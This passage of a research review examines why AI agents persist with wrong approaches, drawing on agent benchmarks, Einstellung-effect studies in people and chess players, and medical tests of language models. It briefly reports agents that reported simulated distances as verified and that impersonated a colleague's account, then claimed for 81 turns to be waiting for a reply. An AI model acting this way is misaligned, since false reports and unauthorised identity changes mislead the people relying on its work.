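# How feedback loops lock AI agents into wrong approaches

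## Refinement loops and what it means to be locked in

An AI agent is a large language model that works on a task over many steps. It uses tools, such as a file editor or a web search, and reads what each tool returns before choosing the next step. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) formally defines how agents differ from ordinary chatbots. A chatbot is usually trained on single-step tasks (T = 1), where the episode ends once it answers the prompt. At each of an agent's many steps, it observes only part of the state of the world and can output an action as well as text. An action either fetches new information or changes something outside the model, and its effect is not fully predictable.

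An agent keeps getting results as it works, so it can drop a plan that was bad from the start. Some agents instead spend the whole run repairing the plan's details. This is called lock-in, and deciding which runs count as lock-in takes some care.

### One turn of the loop

From one step to the next, a model keeps only what is in its context, the text it can see when it produces its next output. Codex CLI is an example. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) introduces it as OpenAI's agent for changing software on a user's own machine, and InfoQ (2026) describes its cycle. The program sends the model its instructions and the user's request. The model replies with reasoning, typically steps in a plan, or with a request to run a tool. The program runs the tool, appends the reasoning and the tool call to the text, and sends everything to the model again, until the model signals that it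 is done. By the tenth step, much of what the model reads is its own earlier work.

A refinement loop is a cycle of attempt, feedback and revision in which each attempt starts from the last. Suppose an online shop in New York has a bug: when a customer orders at nine in the evening, the invoice shows the next day's date. The owner gives an agent the code and one failing test. The agent guesses that the bug is in `invoice.py`, the file that prints dates, and changes the date format there. The test fails. The agent then decides that the printing code ignores the time zone, and adds a correction to `invoice.py`. The test fails again with the same wrong date. The agent adds a special rule for evening orders, also in `invoice.py`, and gets the same result a third time.

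The fault is in `orders.py`, which converts the time of each order to Greenwich time before saving it, so the date has already moved forward when the invoice code reads it. The test checks the saved order without running the invoice code, and its failure message names `orders.py`. All of this was available to the agent after its first attempt. By the third, the context also holds three patches to `invoice.py` and three explanations that place the fault there. The full record of such a run, with the agent's reasoning, its actions and their results, is called its trajectory.

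### Self-critique and external feedback

The failing test is external feedback because it comes from outside the model, as a person's correction would. Self-critique is a model's feedback on its own work without new outside information. If the agent had only reread its patch and commented on it, the comment would have been based on the same guess as the patch.

Two 2023 papers proposed reflection as a way to improve a model's answers. *Self-Refine* has one model write an answer, comment on it and rewrite it, with no further training, and reported gains of 5 to 40% over asking the model once. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) built a similar loop for agents. After each failed try, an evaluator scores the attempt, a model writes a short lesson from the score and the record of the attempt, and the agent reads that lesson at the start of its next try. One agent in a simulated household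 had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picked up the mug from the desk where the lamp stood, moved away, and then could not use the lamp. Its written lesson was to find the lamp first, and it succeeded on the second try. With this loop, GPT-4 solved 91% of the short programming problems in HumanEval, compared with 80% without it.

Shinn and colleagues tested how much of the gain came from reflection and how much from feedback, using 50 hard problems in Rust. GPT-4 alone solved 60% of them. With reflection but no tests to run, it solved 52%, because it kept editing programs without any way to tell whether they were already right. With tests but no written reflection it solved 60%, and with both it solved 68%. These numbers are uncertain, since eight points on 50 problems is only four problems. The model also wrote the tests itself, although running them gave it new information.

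Shinn and colleagues also tested Reflexion on WebShop, a simulated online store where the agent must find the product a customer describes. They stopped after four rounds because the agent was not improving and its reflections were not helping. They concluded that Reflexion cannot solve tasks that need a lot of exploration.

*Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang et al., 2023) named a related problem, degeneration of thought, in which a model that has become confident in an answer stops producing new ideas when it reflects, even if the answer is wrong. In the paper's example, a model is asked how many times a small circle turns as it rolls once around the outside of a circle three times as wide. The correct answer is four, because the small circle's centre travels around a circle four times its own radius. The model answered three, the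 ratio of the circumferences, then reviewed its work, confirmed that it had understood the problem and used the correct formula, and answered three again. On 200 trick questions of this sort, self-reflection raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 26.0% to 27.5%, a gain of three correct answers.

Liang and colleagues, who proposed a debate between several models as a remedy, suggested three causes: biases from the training data, rigidity, and a lack of external feedback. Rigidity seems more like another name for the problem than a cause of it. The lack of feedback is a plausible cause, but it can't fully explain the problem in agents, which get outside feedback all the time. The agent working on the shop's code, for example, had a test result after every patch.

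### Strategy and execution

That agent never changed its strategy, or overall approach, which was to repair how invoices print dates. It changed only the execution, meaning the details of how it carried out that approach. Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, defined this distinction precisely for agents that train other language models. Changing the training algorithm, the data source or the stages of training is a change of strategy, while tuning a learning rate, reformatting data or fixing a bug is execution.

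They also split up the amount by which a run falls short. Write V(s, x) for the score that strategy s gets with settings x, V\*(s) for the best score that any settings can give s, and V\* for the best score of any strategy. If a run starts with strategy s₁ and never leaves it, then

V\* − V(run) = [V\* − V\*(s₁)] + [V\*(s₁) − V(run)]

where V(run) is the best score the run achieved. The first bracket is the loss from strategy and the second the loss from execution. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the best strategy can reach 80 points, the agent's strategy can reach 60 at most, and the agent has got to 55. It is 25 points short. Better tuning can win back 5 of those and will never touch the other 20. Meanwhile the climb from 50 to 55 looks like progress.

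In bug fixing, the line between refining a strategy and switching to a new one is harder to draw. Moving from `invoice.py` to `orders.py` is clearly a new strategy because it is based on a new diagnosis, but moving to another function in the same file may or may not be.

### Four conditions for lock-in

Lock-in is continuing to refine a wrong approach when the evidence against it is available and a better one is within reach. Four things have to hold:

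1. The approach is wrong: no amount of refinement will make it solve the task.
2. A better approach is within the agent's ability.
3. Evidence against the current approach is available to the agent.
4. The agent keeps investing in the current approach anyway.

The shop's agent meets all four, assuming that it could have repaired `orders.py` once it looked there.

An agent that could not have found a better approach lacks skill and is not locked in. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) studied 19 coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. All 19 failed on 12 bugs that human annotators had judged to need less than an hour and whose known repair changes at most ten lines of a single file. The best agents found the right file in all 12 cases, but in ten of them they patched a symptom instead of the cause or misjudged how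 far the repair should reach. Since every agent failed, probably none of them could find the better approach, even though the failures look a lot like the invoice case. The patches also passed the agents' own tests, so the agents had no sign of failure to ignore.

An agent can also stay with one approach for a long time because the problem is hard. The approach may be right but slow, or nobody may have a better one.

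Reasonable persistence can look like lock-in until the end of a run. Mehtiyev and Assunção compare two runs of 32 steps each on the same bug. One agent read the code first, tried several failed patches, and finally got a passing test. The other started patching at its first step and never got out of the cycle of patch and error. Persistence is reasonable when the failures are evidence against only the latest detail of an approach, not the approach itself. The agent patching `invoice.py` would have had a reason to continue if each patch had cleared one error and exposed a new one, but it got the same failure three times. Agents can also give up too early. On one of the 12 bugs that no agent solved, a top agent had a correct fix and abandoned it.

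One way to show that a better approach was within an agent's reach is to run the agent on the same task several times. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, reports that a single capable model succeeds in some runs and fails in others, and a success in one run is good evidence that the model had the ability in the others. Another way is to give the agent a different strategy and see whether it can carry it out. When Lim and colleagues did this, the agent carried out the unfamiliar strategy and even extended it.

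*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, something in the trajectory contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In most of these cases, the evidence was in an agent's input but the agent never mentioned it. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One noted that its distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. When agents did respond to a problem, they typically made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief.

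These figures need some caution because a language model did the labelling, and Wang and colleagues have not yet had people check the labels. They also looked only at failed runs, and agents may ignore contrary evidence in successful runs too.

One real run that they retell comes close to the pure case. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. Instead of searching the staff directory, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for a reply, although two observations in the record showed the mistake. Waiting may not count as investing in an approach, but it used up the rest of the run.

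Other researchers define lock-in differently, which matters when comparing their numbers. Lim and colleagues call a run locked in if its strategy never changes, even if it happened to pick the best strategy first. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) mark three points in a failed coding run: the decisive error, the "lock" after which the agent makes no correct recovery, and the first visible sign of trouble. In their illustration, these fall at steps 4, 7 and 14. Between steps 7 and 14, the run is locked by their definition, but it would be too early to call it lock-in under the four conditions because no outside signal has reached the agent.

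### Why a long failed run proves little

A long failed run can have causes other than lock-in. In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, Majgaonkar and colleagues (2025) found that coding agents' failed runs were longer on average than their successful ones, by 12.6% to 82.5% for the two agents they compared in detail. An agent stuck in a loop would produce this pattern, but so would one that meets some hard bugs, because hard bugs take more steps and more often end in failure.

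Mehtiyev and Assunção used 9,374 trajectories to try to separate these explanations. For each of their 19 agents, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14.0% to 111.9%. But when they compared different agents on the same bug, successful runs were longer on 263 of 416 bugs, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed runs. This may only be because better agents take more steps. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, EsfandyariDoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) raise a similar concern about software that predicts failure during a run. A predictor that does well across many tasks may only be detecting which tasks are hard, so they compare repeated attempts by the same model at the same task.

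Even then, a run can go wrong by chance. Lee describes agents as drifting at random off the paths that usually lead to a solution, and estimates that each step off the path makes the next step 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off it too. Such a run can get steadily worse without the agent being committed to any strategy. To establish lock-in, someone has to read the trajectory, identify the agent's strategy, find the evidence against it, and check what the agent did after seeing that evidence.

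People have a similar problem, called the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution comes to mind first and keeps them from finding a better one. Abraham Luchins showed this in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water.

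## How a familiar solution hides a better one, in people and in language models

Luchins asked people to measure out an exact amount of water with three unmarked jars. Suppose jar A holds 21 units, B holds 127 and C holds 3, and the target is 100. The solver fills B, then pours from it to fill A once, which leaves 106 units, and C twice, which leaves 100. The formula is B − A − 2C.

After several puzzles that need this formula, the solver gets jars A, B and C, which hold 23, 49 and 3, and a target of 20. The formula still works, because 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but it is much quicker to fill A and pour off enough to fill C, since 23 − 3 = 20. In a later puzzle the jars hold 28, 76 and 3, and the target is 25. The formula now gives 42, and only the shorter method works, since 28 − 3 = 25.

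### What practice does to the solver

Luchins took the idea from unpublished experiments that Zener and Duncker ran in Berlin between 1925 and 1930, according to a thesis reviewing the early work, *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving* (Shulman, 1951). Luchins's participants solved six puzzles that required the long formula. They then got two puzzles that either method could solve, one that only the short method could solve, and two more that either could solve. He tested thousands of people of all ages. In one group of college freshmen, 77% of the solutions to the first two puzzles that allowed either method used the long formula. On the last two, the figure was still above 60%, although the students had just seen a puzzle that the formula could not solve. Some people gave up on that puzzle and called it impossible (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014, *Why Good Thoughts Block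 Better Ones*).

Shulman doubted that the long solutions to the two-way puzzles were much of a mistake. Someone who has just drilled the formula can apply it in a few seconds, and would probably lose time by looking for a shorter solution. His own experiment with ten rats avoids this objection because the detour took real effort. The rats first learned a short, direct path to food. Shulman then used a harness to force each rat along a zigzag path about fifty times. When he took the harness off, they ran the zigzag far more often than they had before, even though the direct path was still open.

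In *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, Crooks and McNeil (2009) gave 81 students between 0 and 40 long-formula practice puzzles, followed by the same five test puzzles in Luchins's order. They told the students to work quickly and accurately.

| Number of practice puzzles | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short method on both of the first two-way puzzles | 76% | 22% | 27% | 0% | 12% | 7% |
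| Solved the puzzle that only the short method solves | 95% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 43% |
| Short method on both of the last two-way puzzles | 95% | 89% | 73% | 60% | 38% | 29% |

Luchins had claimed that practice beyond the first puzzle makes no difference, and Crooks and McNeil conclude that he was wrong. His claim was nearly right for the first two-way puzzles, where most of the drop comes with a single practice puzzle. The harm from heavy practice shows up on the puzzle that the formula can't solve. Everybody solved it after five or ten practice puzzles, but fewer than half did after 40. Each group that practised had only about a dozen students, so the smaller differences in the table mean little.

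The timings weaken Shulman's objection a bit. Even after 40 practice puzzles, students still spent an average of 18 seconds on the last one, so a quick look for a shorter method might have been worthwhile.

Under the four conditions set out earlier, a student who uses the long formula on a two-way puzzle is not locked in, because the formula gives the right answer. The puzzle with the 28-unit jar comes closer to lock-in, because the formula fails, the short method is a single subtraction, and the student can see that 42 is not the required 25. But a student who calls the puzzle impossible has given up on the formula without thinking of another method, which is a different way of being stuck from patching the same file again and again.

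### Where chess players look

People in these experiments had learned the formula only minutes earlier. Chess players bring solutions they have known for years, and a researcher can record where on the board they look.

In an experiment that Bilalić and McLeod began in 2007 and published with Fernand Gobet in 2008, five expert chess players had to find the fastest checkmate on a board that contained two. The familiar one was the smothered mate, a five-move sequence in which a player sacrifices the queen so that an enemy piece blocks its own king's escape. The other took three moves and is much less well known. After 37 seconds on average, all five players insisted that the smothered mate was the fastest. They said, and believed, that they had looked for a shorter one, but an infrared camera showed that their gaze had stayed on the squares of the smothered mate.

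The researchers also used a board with one bishop moved so that the smothered mate failed but the three-move mate still worked. The players looked at the same squares first, saw that the smothered mate was impossible, then turned to the rest of the board and soon found the shorter mate. They were shocked to hear that it had been on the first board too, and one protested, "I would have noticed such a simple solution."

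This experiment is strong despite having only five players. They found the three-move mate once the bishop ruled out the familiar one, so it was within their ability. If they had missed it on both boards, they might have been too weak to find it, and the result would have shown nothing about the effect of familiar ideas.

In *Inflexibility of experts—Reality or myth?*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) measured the size of the effect in chess players ranging from candidate masters to international masters. When the position contained a familiar solution, these players did about as well as players three standard deviations weaker did on a position without the familiar solution.

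*The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) explains this as a bias in attention. The first idea directs a player's attention towards information that fits it and away from information that doesn't, even while the player believes they are searching with an open mind. In ordinary positions the bias is useful because it leads to a fast answer. Something similar seems to happen with the water jars. *Using position rather than color at the traffic light*, a study of attention deficit disorder, summarises recordings in which people thinking aloud kept starting with the wrong jar while they searched for another method.

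Eye movements alone can't show that attention is the cause, because a player may stare at the smothered-mate squares after he has already decided on the smothered mate. The two-board comparison shows that the familiar solution hides the better one, and the eye movements suggest a plausible explanation of how.

### A good move holds attention and a blunder mostly lets go

In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, Sheridan and Reingold (2013) studied what happens when the familiar move is bad. They recruited 17 experts and 17 novices and gave them up to three minutes per board to choose White's best move. The novices were all active club players. Each player saw 12 boards, including eight meant to disguise the study's purpose. On the other four, White seemed to have a familiar checkmate in one corner, but one of Black's pieces prevented it. The best move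 was elsewhere on the board.

On one of these four boards, the familiar move was still good for White but not the best. On the other three, it was a blunder that lost pieces or badly weakened White's position.

The players looked at the familiar corner almost at once, after 0.4 seconds on average for the experts and 0.7 seconds for the novices. Most players later said that they had considered the familiar move first. When that move was good but not the best, eight of the 17 experts and eight of the 17 novices chose it. When it was a blunder, no expert chose it and most novices avoided it.

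Sheridan and Reingold divided each player's time on a board into quarters and measured how much of each quarter the player spent looking at the corner with the familiar move. On the good-move board, the 16 players who chose the familiar move looked at that corner just as much at the end as at the start, while the nine experts who found the best move gradually looked at it less. On the blunder boards, both experts and novices gradually looked at it less.

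The same data show that looking time is an imperfect measure of fixation. The experts who found the best move kept returning to the corner for short glances, apparently to work out how their new move would affect the pieces there. Anyone who measured only total looking time would mistake some of this planning for fixation.

In Sheridan and Reingold's sample, experts chose the familiar, good-but-not-best move exactly as often as novices did. This casts doubt on Bilalić and McLeod's suggestion that greater expertise makes people more immune to the effect, which they base on some grandmasters finding the hidden solution. Expertise did help the players who avoided the familiar move to find the best one.

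#### Why partial success may be worse than failure

Sheridan and Reingold think the blunders gave the players feedback. A player who works out that a familiar move loses a queen has a reason to search again, but one who sees that the move improves White's position may feel the problem is solved. The water jar results fit this explanation. After ten practice puzzles, no student used the short method on both of the first two puzzles that the formula could also solve. When the formula stopped working, all of them found the short method, and 60% then used it on both of the remaining puzzles.

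People seem to stick more firmly with an approach that partly succeeds than with one that plainly fails. Feedback may therefore fail to correct a plan, because partial success is also feedback and encourages people to continue.

The evidence for this is weaker than the contrast suggests. Only one chess board had a familiar move that was good but not the best, and every player saw it before the three blunder boards, so by then some may have learned to distrust a tempting position in the corner. Six of the 16 players who chose the good move wrongly believed that it gave checkmate, so to them it looked like a complete success.

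Failure doesn't always make people give up a familiar formula either. After 40 practice puzzles, most students could not solve the puzzle on which the formula failed. Failing at a different task can even make people rely on the formula more. Shulman describes a 1950 experiment in which Richard Christie first frustrated people with an unsolvable task. They then tried the long formula more often on a water-jar puzzle it could not solve.

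The agent in the invoice example got the same plain failure three times and kept patching the same file. If it behaved like Sheridan and Reingold's players, it would have looked elsewhere. One difference is that a player who sees that a move loses the queen knows the move is bad, but an agent that sees a test fail knows only that its latest patch is bad. It still has to infer that the diagnosis behind all three patches is wrong.

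Partial success probably matters more when an agent gets a score. The climb from 50 to 55 points in the earlier example would be like the good chess move, a real improvement with no sign that something better exists elsewhere. This prediction is based on a few dozen chess players, and the research agents that keep their default training strategy will be a better test of it.

### A strong prior or a blocked alternative

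Most direct tests of the Einstellung effect in language models use medical cases. Human radiologists often make a similar mistake, stopping at the first abnormality they find on a chest X-ray and overlooking a second one that they would see at once if it were alone. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that the bias in attention behind the Einstellung effect could also explain these misses, though they add that researchers still dispute the cause.

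A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, so it easily produces common combinations. Its first answer in a given case is likely to be the one that usually goes with similar cases. The model therefore has a prior, an expectation that exists before it processes the details of the case.

A wrong answer that follows a strong prior is not necessarily an Einstellung effect. It can even come from good reasoning. For two possible diagnoses A and B and a finding e, Bayes' rule gives

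P(A | e) / P(B | e) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(e | A) / P(e | B)]

The left side is how many times as likely A is as B once the doctor knows about e. If A is nine times as common as B, and e is three times as likely in patients with B as in patients with A, then A is still three times as likely as B. The doctor is right to stay with A, even though some patients will turn out to have B.

To show an Einstellung effect, an experimenter has to remove the familiar solution from the problem, as moving the bishop did, and show that the same solver then finds the better one. Without this test, the experimenter can't rule out that a model missed the better solution because it didn't know it.

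The first well-known test, by Naeini and colleagues in 2023, used the British quiz show *Only Connect*. In the show's wall round, players sort 16 clues into four groups, and the setters include clues that seem to belong together but don't. The paper's title, *Large language models are fixated by red herrings*, has helped make the Einstellung effect a common label for model errors. The models it tested are now mainly of historical interest, and later tests deserve more attention.

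### Exam questions that invite the usual answer

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces mARC-QA, a test of 100 multiple-choice questions that tempt a reader into a routine answer. In one question, the patient takes an anticoagulant, a drug that reduces clotting. Medical texts often mention such drugs together with bleeding in the brain. One of the answers is a brain bleed, which is impossible because the patient has no brain. Other questions put a laboratory value close to a familiar cutoff but give a reason why the cutoff doesn't apply. In 53 of the questions, one option is to seek more information before acting.

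Five physicians averaged 66%. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%, and OpenAI's o1 scored 48%. On one question, about measuring blood pressure in an amputated limb, o1 recommended taking it from the forehead and mentioned special forehead cuffs, which don't exist.

Kim and colleagues say that these results show the Einstellung effect. The models often gave the expected answer when it was wrong, but the test has no matching questions without the familiar cue, so nobody can tell how many a model would have got right without it. The forehead cuff looks more like a false belief than correct knowledge hidden by the familiar cue. Ignorance is a less likely explanation because the questions need only basic medical knowledge, but physicians missed a third of them on average. Kim and colleagues concede that expert review of the questions does not establish that the test measures the Einstellung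 effect.

mARC-QA also differs from the chess problem because it is multiple choice. The model only has to select the right answer from among the options, whereas the chess players had to think of the three-move mate themselves and never did.

Kim and colleagues ran each model 15 times on every question, with tiny changes to the patient's age. The repeats give some idea of which questions a model was able to answer. Of the 20 questions that most of the physicians missed, DeepSeek-R1 got nine right in at least 11 of the 15 runs, got eight wrong in at least 11 runs, and fell in between on the other three. On those three, the model could find the right answer but often didn't. The eight it usually got wrong could be due to fixation or to a lack of knowledge. The nine it usually got right show that a model can avoid a familiar answer that misleads most physicians.

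o1 came out in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, so their scores are too old to show how often such questions mislead today's models.

### Paired cases with one changed fact

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, made a change more like moving the bishop in the chess problem. They built 5,383 pairs of patient descriptions covering 49 diseases. Each pair has a control case, typical of one disease, and a trap case that changes only the facts that distinguish this disease from a close rival.

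In one pair of cases, a 22-year-old man has sudden, stabbing chest pain, shortness of breath, a fast heartbeat and low oxygen. He smokes and has a family history of collapsed lungs. In the control case, he has had a collapsed lung before, and that is the right diagnosis again. The trap case changes only that detail, replacing it with an earlier blood clot in a deep vein, which makes a clot in the lungs the better diagnosis. The model in the example diagnosed a collapsed lung both times.

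Their main measure, the bias trap rate, counts how often this happens to a model that got the control case right:

trap rate = (pairs with the control diagnosis given in both cases) / (pairs with the control case right)

The last column below shows how often the same models changed to the right diagnosis. Each figure is the share of pairs a model solved completely, divided by the share of control cases it solved.

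| Model | Control cases right | Kept the old diagnosis in the trap case | Changed to the right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 51.9% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 60.9% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 43.0% | 29% |
| Qwen3-14B | 44.1% | 54.2% | 26% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 43.5% | 29% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.5% | 43.3% | 28% |

The remaining answers to the trap cases were some third diagnosis.

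These models were not just following the odds. Chen and colleagues chose control cases for which their source data gave the two rival diagnoses almost the same probability, within half a percentage point, so the left side of Bayes' rule was close to 1 before they changed anything. Replacing a fact that favoured the first disease with one that favours its rival should then have made the rival more likely. A model may have learned a different estimate of how common the two diseases are, but that estimate would have to favour the first disease strongly to outweigh the change.

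It is less clear whether the model could have found the better diagnosis. Chen and colleagues' control case shows that a model can recognise a collapsed lung, the familiar answer, but the trap case requires it to recognise a clot in the lungs. The second board in the chess experiment tested the ability to find the hidden solution. The equivalent control, which is missing here, would be a plain description of a clot in the lungs, without the leftover details that suggest a collapsed lung.

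The way Chen and colleagues checked their cases provides some indirect evidence for this. They kept a pair only if at least two of three models (GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) agreed that the trap case pointed to the new diagnosis. All three were also among the models tested, and they fell into the trap 46% to 61% of the time. So models often accepted a suggested diagnosis that they failed to think of on their own. That is roughly what we would expect if the familiar diagnosis were hiding the other, although agreeing with a suggestion is always easier than coming up with it.

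Using the same models as judges and test-takers is a weakness, because the judges may have approved labels that a doctor would question. But four physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs and approved 96.1%, so this is a smaller worry.

Chen and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning to find out how the errors arose. In over 35% of GPT-5's errors, the reasoning never mentioned the decisive fact, a failure they call blindness. In most of the others, the model mentioned the fact but did too little with it, and in 22% it explained the fact away. The blindness resembles what the chess players did, but written reasoning is weaker evidence than eye tracking because a model can process a fact without writing about it. GPT-5 also sorted the errors, and human experts checked only some of its sorting.

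The results in *MedEinst* only partly support its claim that better models are more susceptible because they have learned the usual patterns too well. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had high trap rates, but Chen and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between a model's size and its robustness. Among the three Qwen3 models in the table, the smallest had the highest trap rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as the two larger Qwen3 models.

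They also claim that debate among several agents, the remedy that Liang and colleagues proposed, reinforces the familiar diagnosis. With Qwen3-32B, however, a debating system had a slightly lower trap rate (40.3%) than the model alone, but accuracy on the control cases fell from 40.3% to 29.7%. A structured procedure that made the model list candidate diagnoses and look up evidence for and against each cut the trap rate from 43.5% to 38.3%. So some of the errors were avoidable, though the procedure also gave the model medical literature it had not had before.

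*MedEinst* is the best evidence so far that language models keep a familiar answer even when the facts of a case contradict it. The leading models it tested are from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them, so its rates may no longer hold. The results so far don't show whether newer models would do better or worse.

### An attempt to copy the practice effect

In the medical tests, the familiar answer comes from training. Luchins created one during his experiment by repeatedly giving people the same kind of puzzle. An agent's long run is more like his experiment, because the agent reads its own recent work before every step.

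Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025), in *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, tried to reproduce this with arithmetic. They used six sums that need several steps, such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?, and six with a shortcut, such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, where a solver can ignore the 7s and add 5 and 9. If practice with the long sums creates a habit, models should then do worse on the shortcut sums or take more steps to solve them.

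Haq and colleagues tested GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. After the long sums, accuracy on the shortcut sums rose in four of the six comparisons, stayed the same in one and fell in only one. There were only six sums, so most of these changes amount to a single answer. The number of steps did not change.

When the models reasoned step by step, they took three steps to solve a shortcut sum whether or not they had seen the long sums first, so practice can't be why they took three. The instruction to reason step by step is a simpler explanation than the mental set that Haq and colleagues see in the results.

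The paper's list of problems also has wrong answers for three of the 12 sums. For example, it gives 15 instead of 16 for 9 + 7 + 6 = ? + 6. A model that solved every sum correctly would therefore be marked right on only four of the six shortcut sums and five of the six long ones. GPT-4o got exactly these scores when it used step-by-step reasoning, both with and without practice. It may have made no mistakes, in which case the sums were too easy to reveal a habit.

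Even a better version of this experiment would leave out repeated failure, which agents face. Luchins's students had solved several puzzles in a row when they reached the one with the shortcut. An agent stuck on a bug has its own failed attempts in its context, along with its explanations of why the next one should work.

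## How a model's own earlier output strengthens its commitment

Before its fourth attempt, the agent with the invoice bug rereads its own failed patches and the reasoning behind them. This text could raise the model's confidence that the fault is in `invoice.py`. It could also make the model's next steps less accurate, or leave few continuations that still lead to the right answer. A model can show one of these effects without the others, so evidence for one does little to establish the others.

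Researchers can study this by changing what a model sees of its own past work, which nobody can do with a person's memory.

### A visible answer gains confidence without new evidence

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small model from Google, 2,000 two-option questions about the latitude of cities. A second message then gave Gemma advice, which the experimenters had attributed to an invented language model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, and let it change its answer. The advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or was blank. Gemma could see its first answer in half of the trials, and in the other half the experimenters had replaced it with "xx".

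| Advice | Changed its answer when it was visible | Changed its answer when it was hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Contrary | 39.2% | 85.0% |
| Blank | 0% | about 12% |
| Agreeing | 0% | almost 0% |
| Average | 13.1% | 32.5% |

(The 12% follows from the other figures in its column.)

When the advice was blank and Gemma's earlier answer was hidden, Gemma was answering the question again, and some answers changed because a model chooses its words partly at random. When Gemma could see its earlier answer, it changed that answer only when the adviser disagreed, and even then less than half as often as when the answer was hidden.

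Some of this could be harmless consistency. But Kumaran and colleagues also measured confidence, using the probability that the model gave to each option. Showing Gemma its first answer raised its confidence in that answer by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer added no new information about the city. They call this effect choice-supportive bias, after people's tendency to think better of an option once they have chosen it.

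To test whether Gemma was just copying the visible answer without rereading the question, the experimenters gave it a question it always got right, which of two numbers was even, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer in 74.5% of trials but its own correct answer in only 8.8%, so it was clearly reading the question. It still kept the wrong answer about a quarter of the time, on a question it could answer perfectly.

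The bias disappeared when the message attributed the visible answer to another language model. Gemma changed the answer in 33.2% of trials when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. The message also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which may have slightly weakened the answer's influence.

An answer from somebody else can still mislead a model, especially if it comes from the user. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, put wrong solutions to programming problems into the context of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Accuracy fell by 36% on average when the wrong solution appeared as the model's own work in five earlier turns, and by 45% when it appeared once, as the user's suggestion. On controversial claims, views presented as the model's own had the larger effect. The models switched sides in 28% of responses after seeing the opposite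 view as their own, and in 18% after seeing it as the user's.

A model's earlier answer can also push a later one the opposite way. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) studied how a model's yes or no to one question affects its answer to a different one, and traced the influence to a single direction in the model's internal activity. Pushing the activity in that direction usually moved the second answer the same way in models without chat training, but in one small chat model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, it moved the second answer the opposite way for 96% of questions. Training seems to affect how a model uses its earlier output.

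#### Contrary advice counts for too much

Kumaran and colleagues also found that models give in too easily. If a model's confidence in its answer is p, and an adviser with accuracy a picks the other option, Bayes' rule gives a new confidence of

p′ = (1 − a)p / [(1 − a)p + a(1 − p)]

If a model is 80% sure of its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to 63% under Bayes' rule, and it should keep its answer. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, disagreement moved its confidence an average of 2.58 times as far as the rule prescribes. A drop of that size would take the model in the example from 80% to 37%, and it would switch. When the advice agreed with Gemma's answer, its confidence moved only 1.1 times as far as the rule prescribes.

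The two biases can partly cancel. Seeing its own first answer brought Gemma's confidence closer to the right level after contrary advice. Its confidence in that answer was on average 0.30 too low when the answer was hidden and 0.09 too high when it was visible. Seeing its answer helped GPT-4o much less. It switched after contrary advice in 83.8% of trials when the answer was visible, compared with 87.9% when it was hidden.

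These results don't mean that a failing test will easily change an agent's diagnosis. When there are only two options, an adviser who rejects one is also recommending the other. The failing test in the invoice example shows that a patch is wrong without identifying a replacement.

### Errors in the history lead to more errors

Long runs would often go wrong even if every step were independent of the last. A model that gets each step right with probability p gets t steps in a row right with probability pᵗ. At 99% per step, about half of all runs contain a mistake by step 69. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) found that real runs go wrong more often than this because p falls as the run goes on.

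Sinha and colleagues used a task that needs no planning. The prompt lists five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn the model gets a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "river" is −30, the totals after those two turns are 12 and −18. The researchers scored each addition separately, so a model that had wrongly written −8 and then added 5 got credit for −3. Without this rule, one early slip would have made every later total count as a new error.

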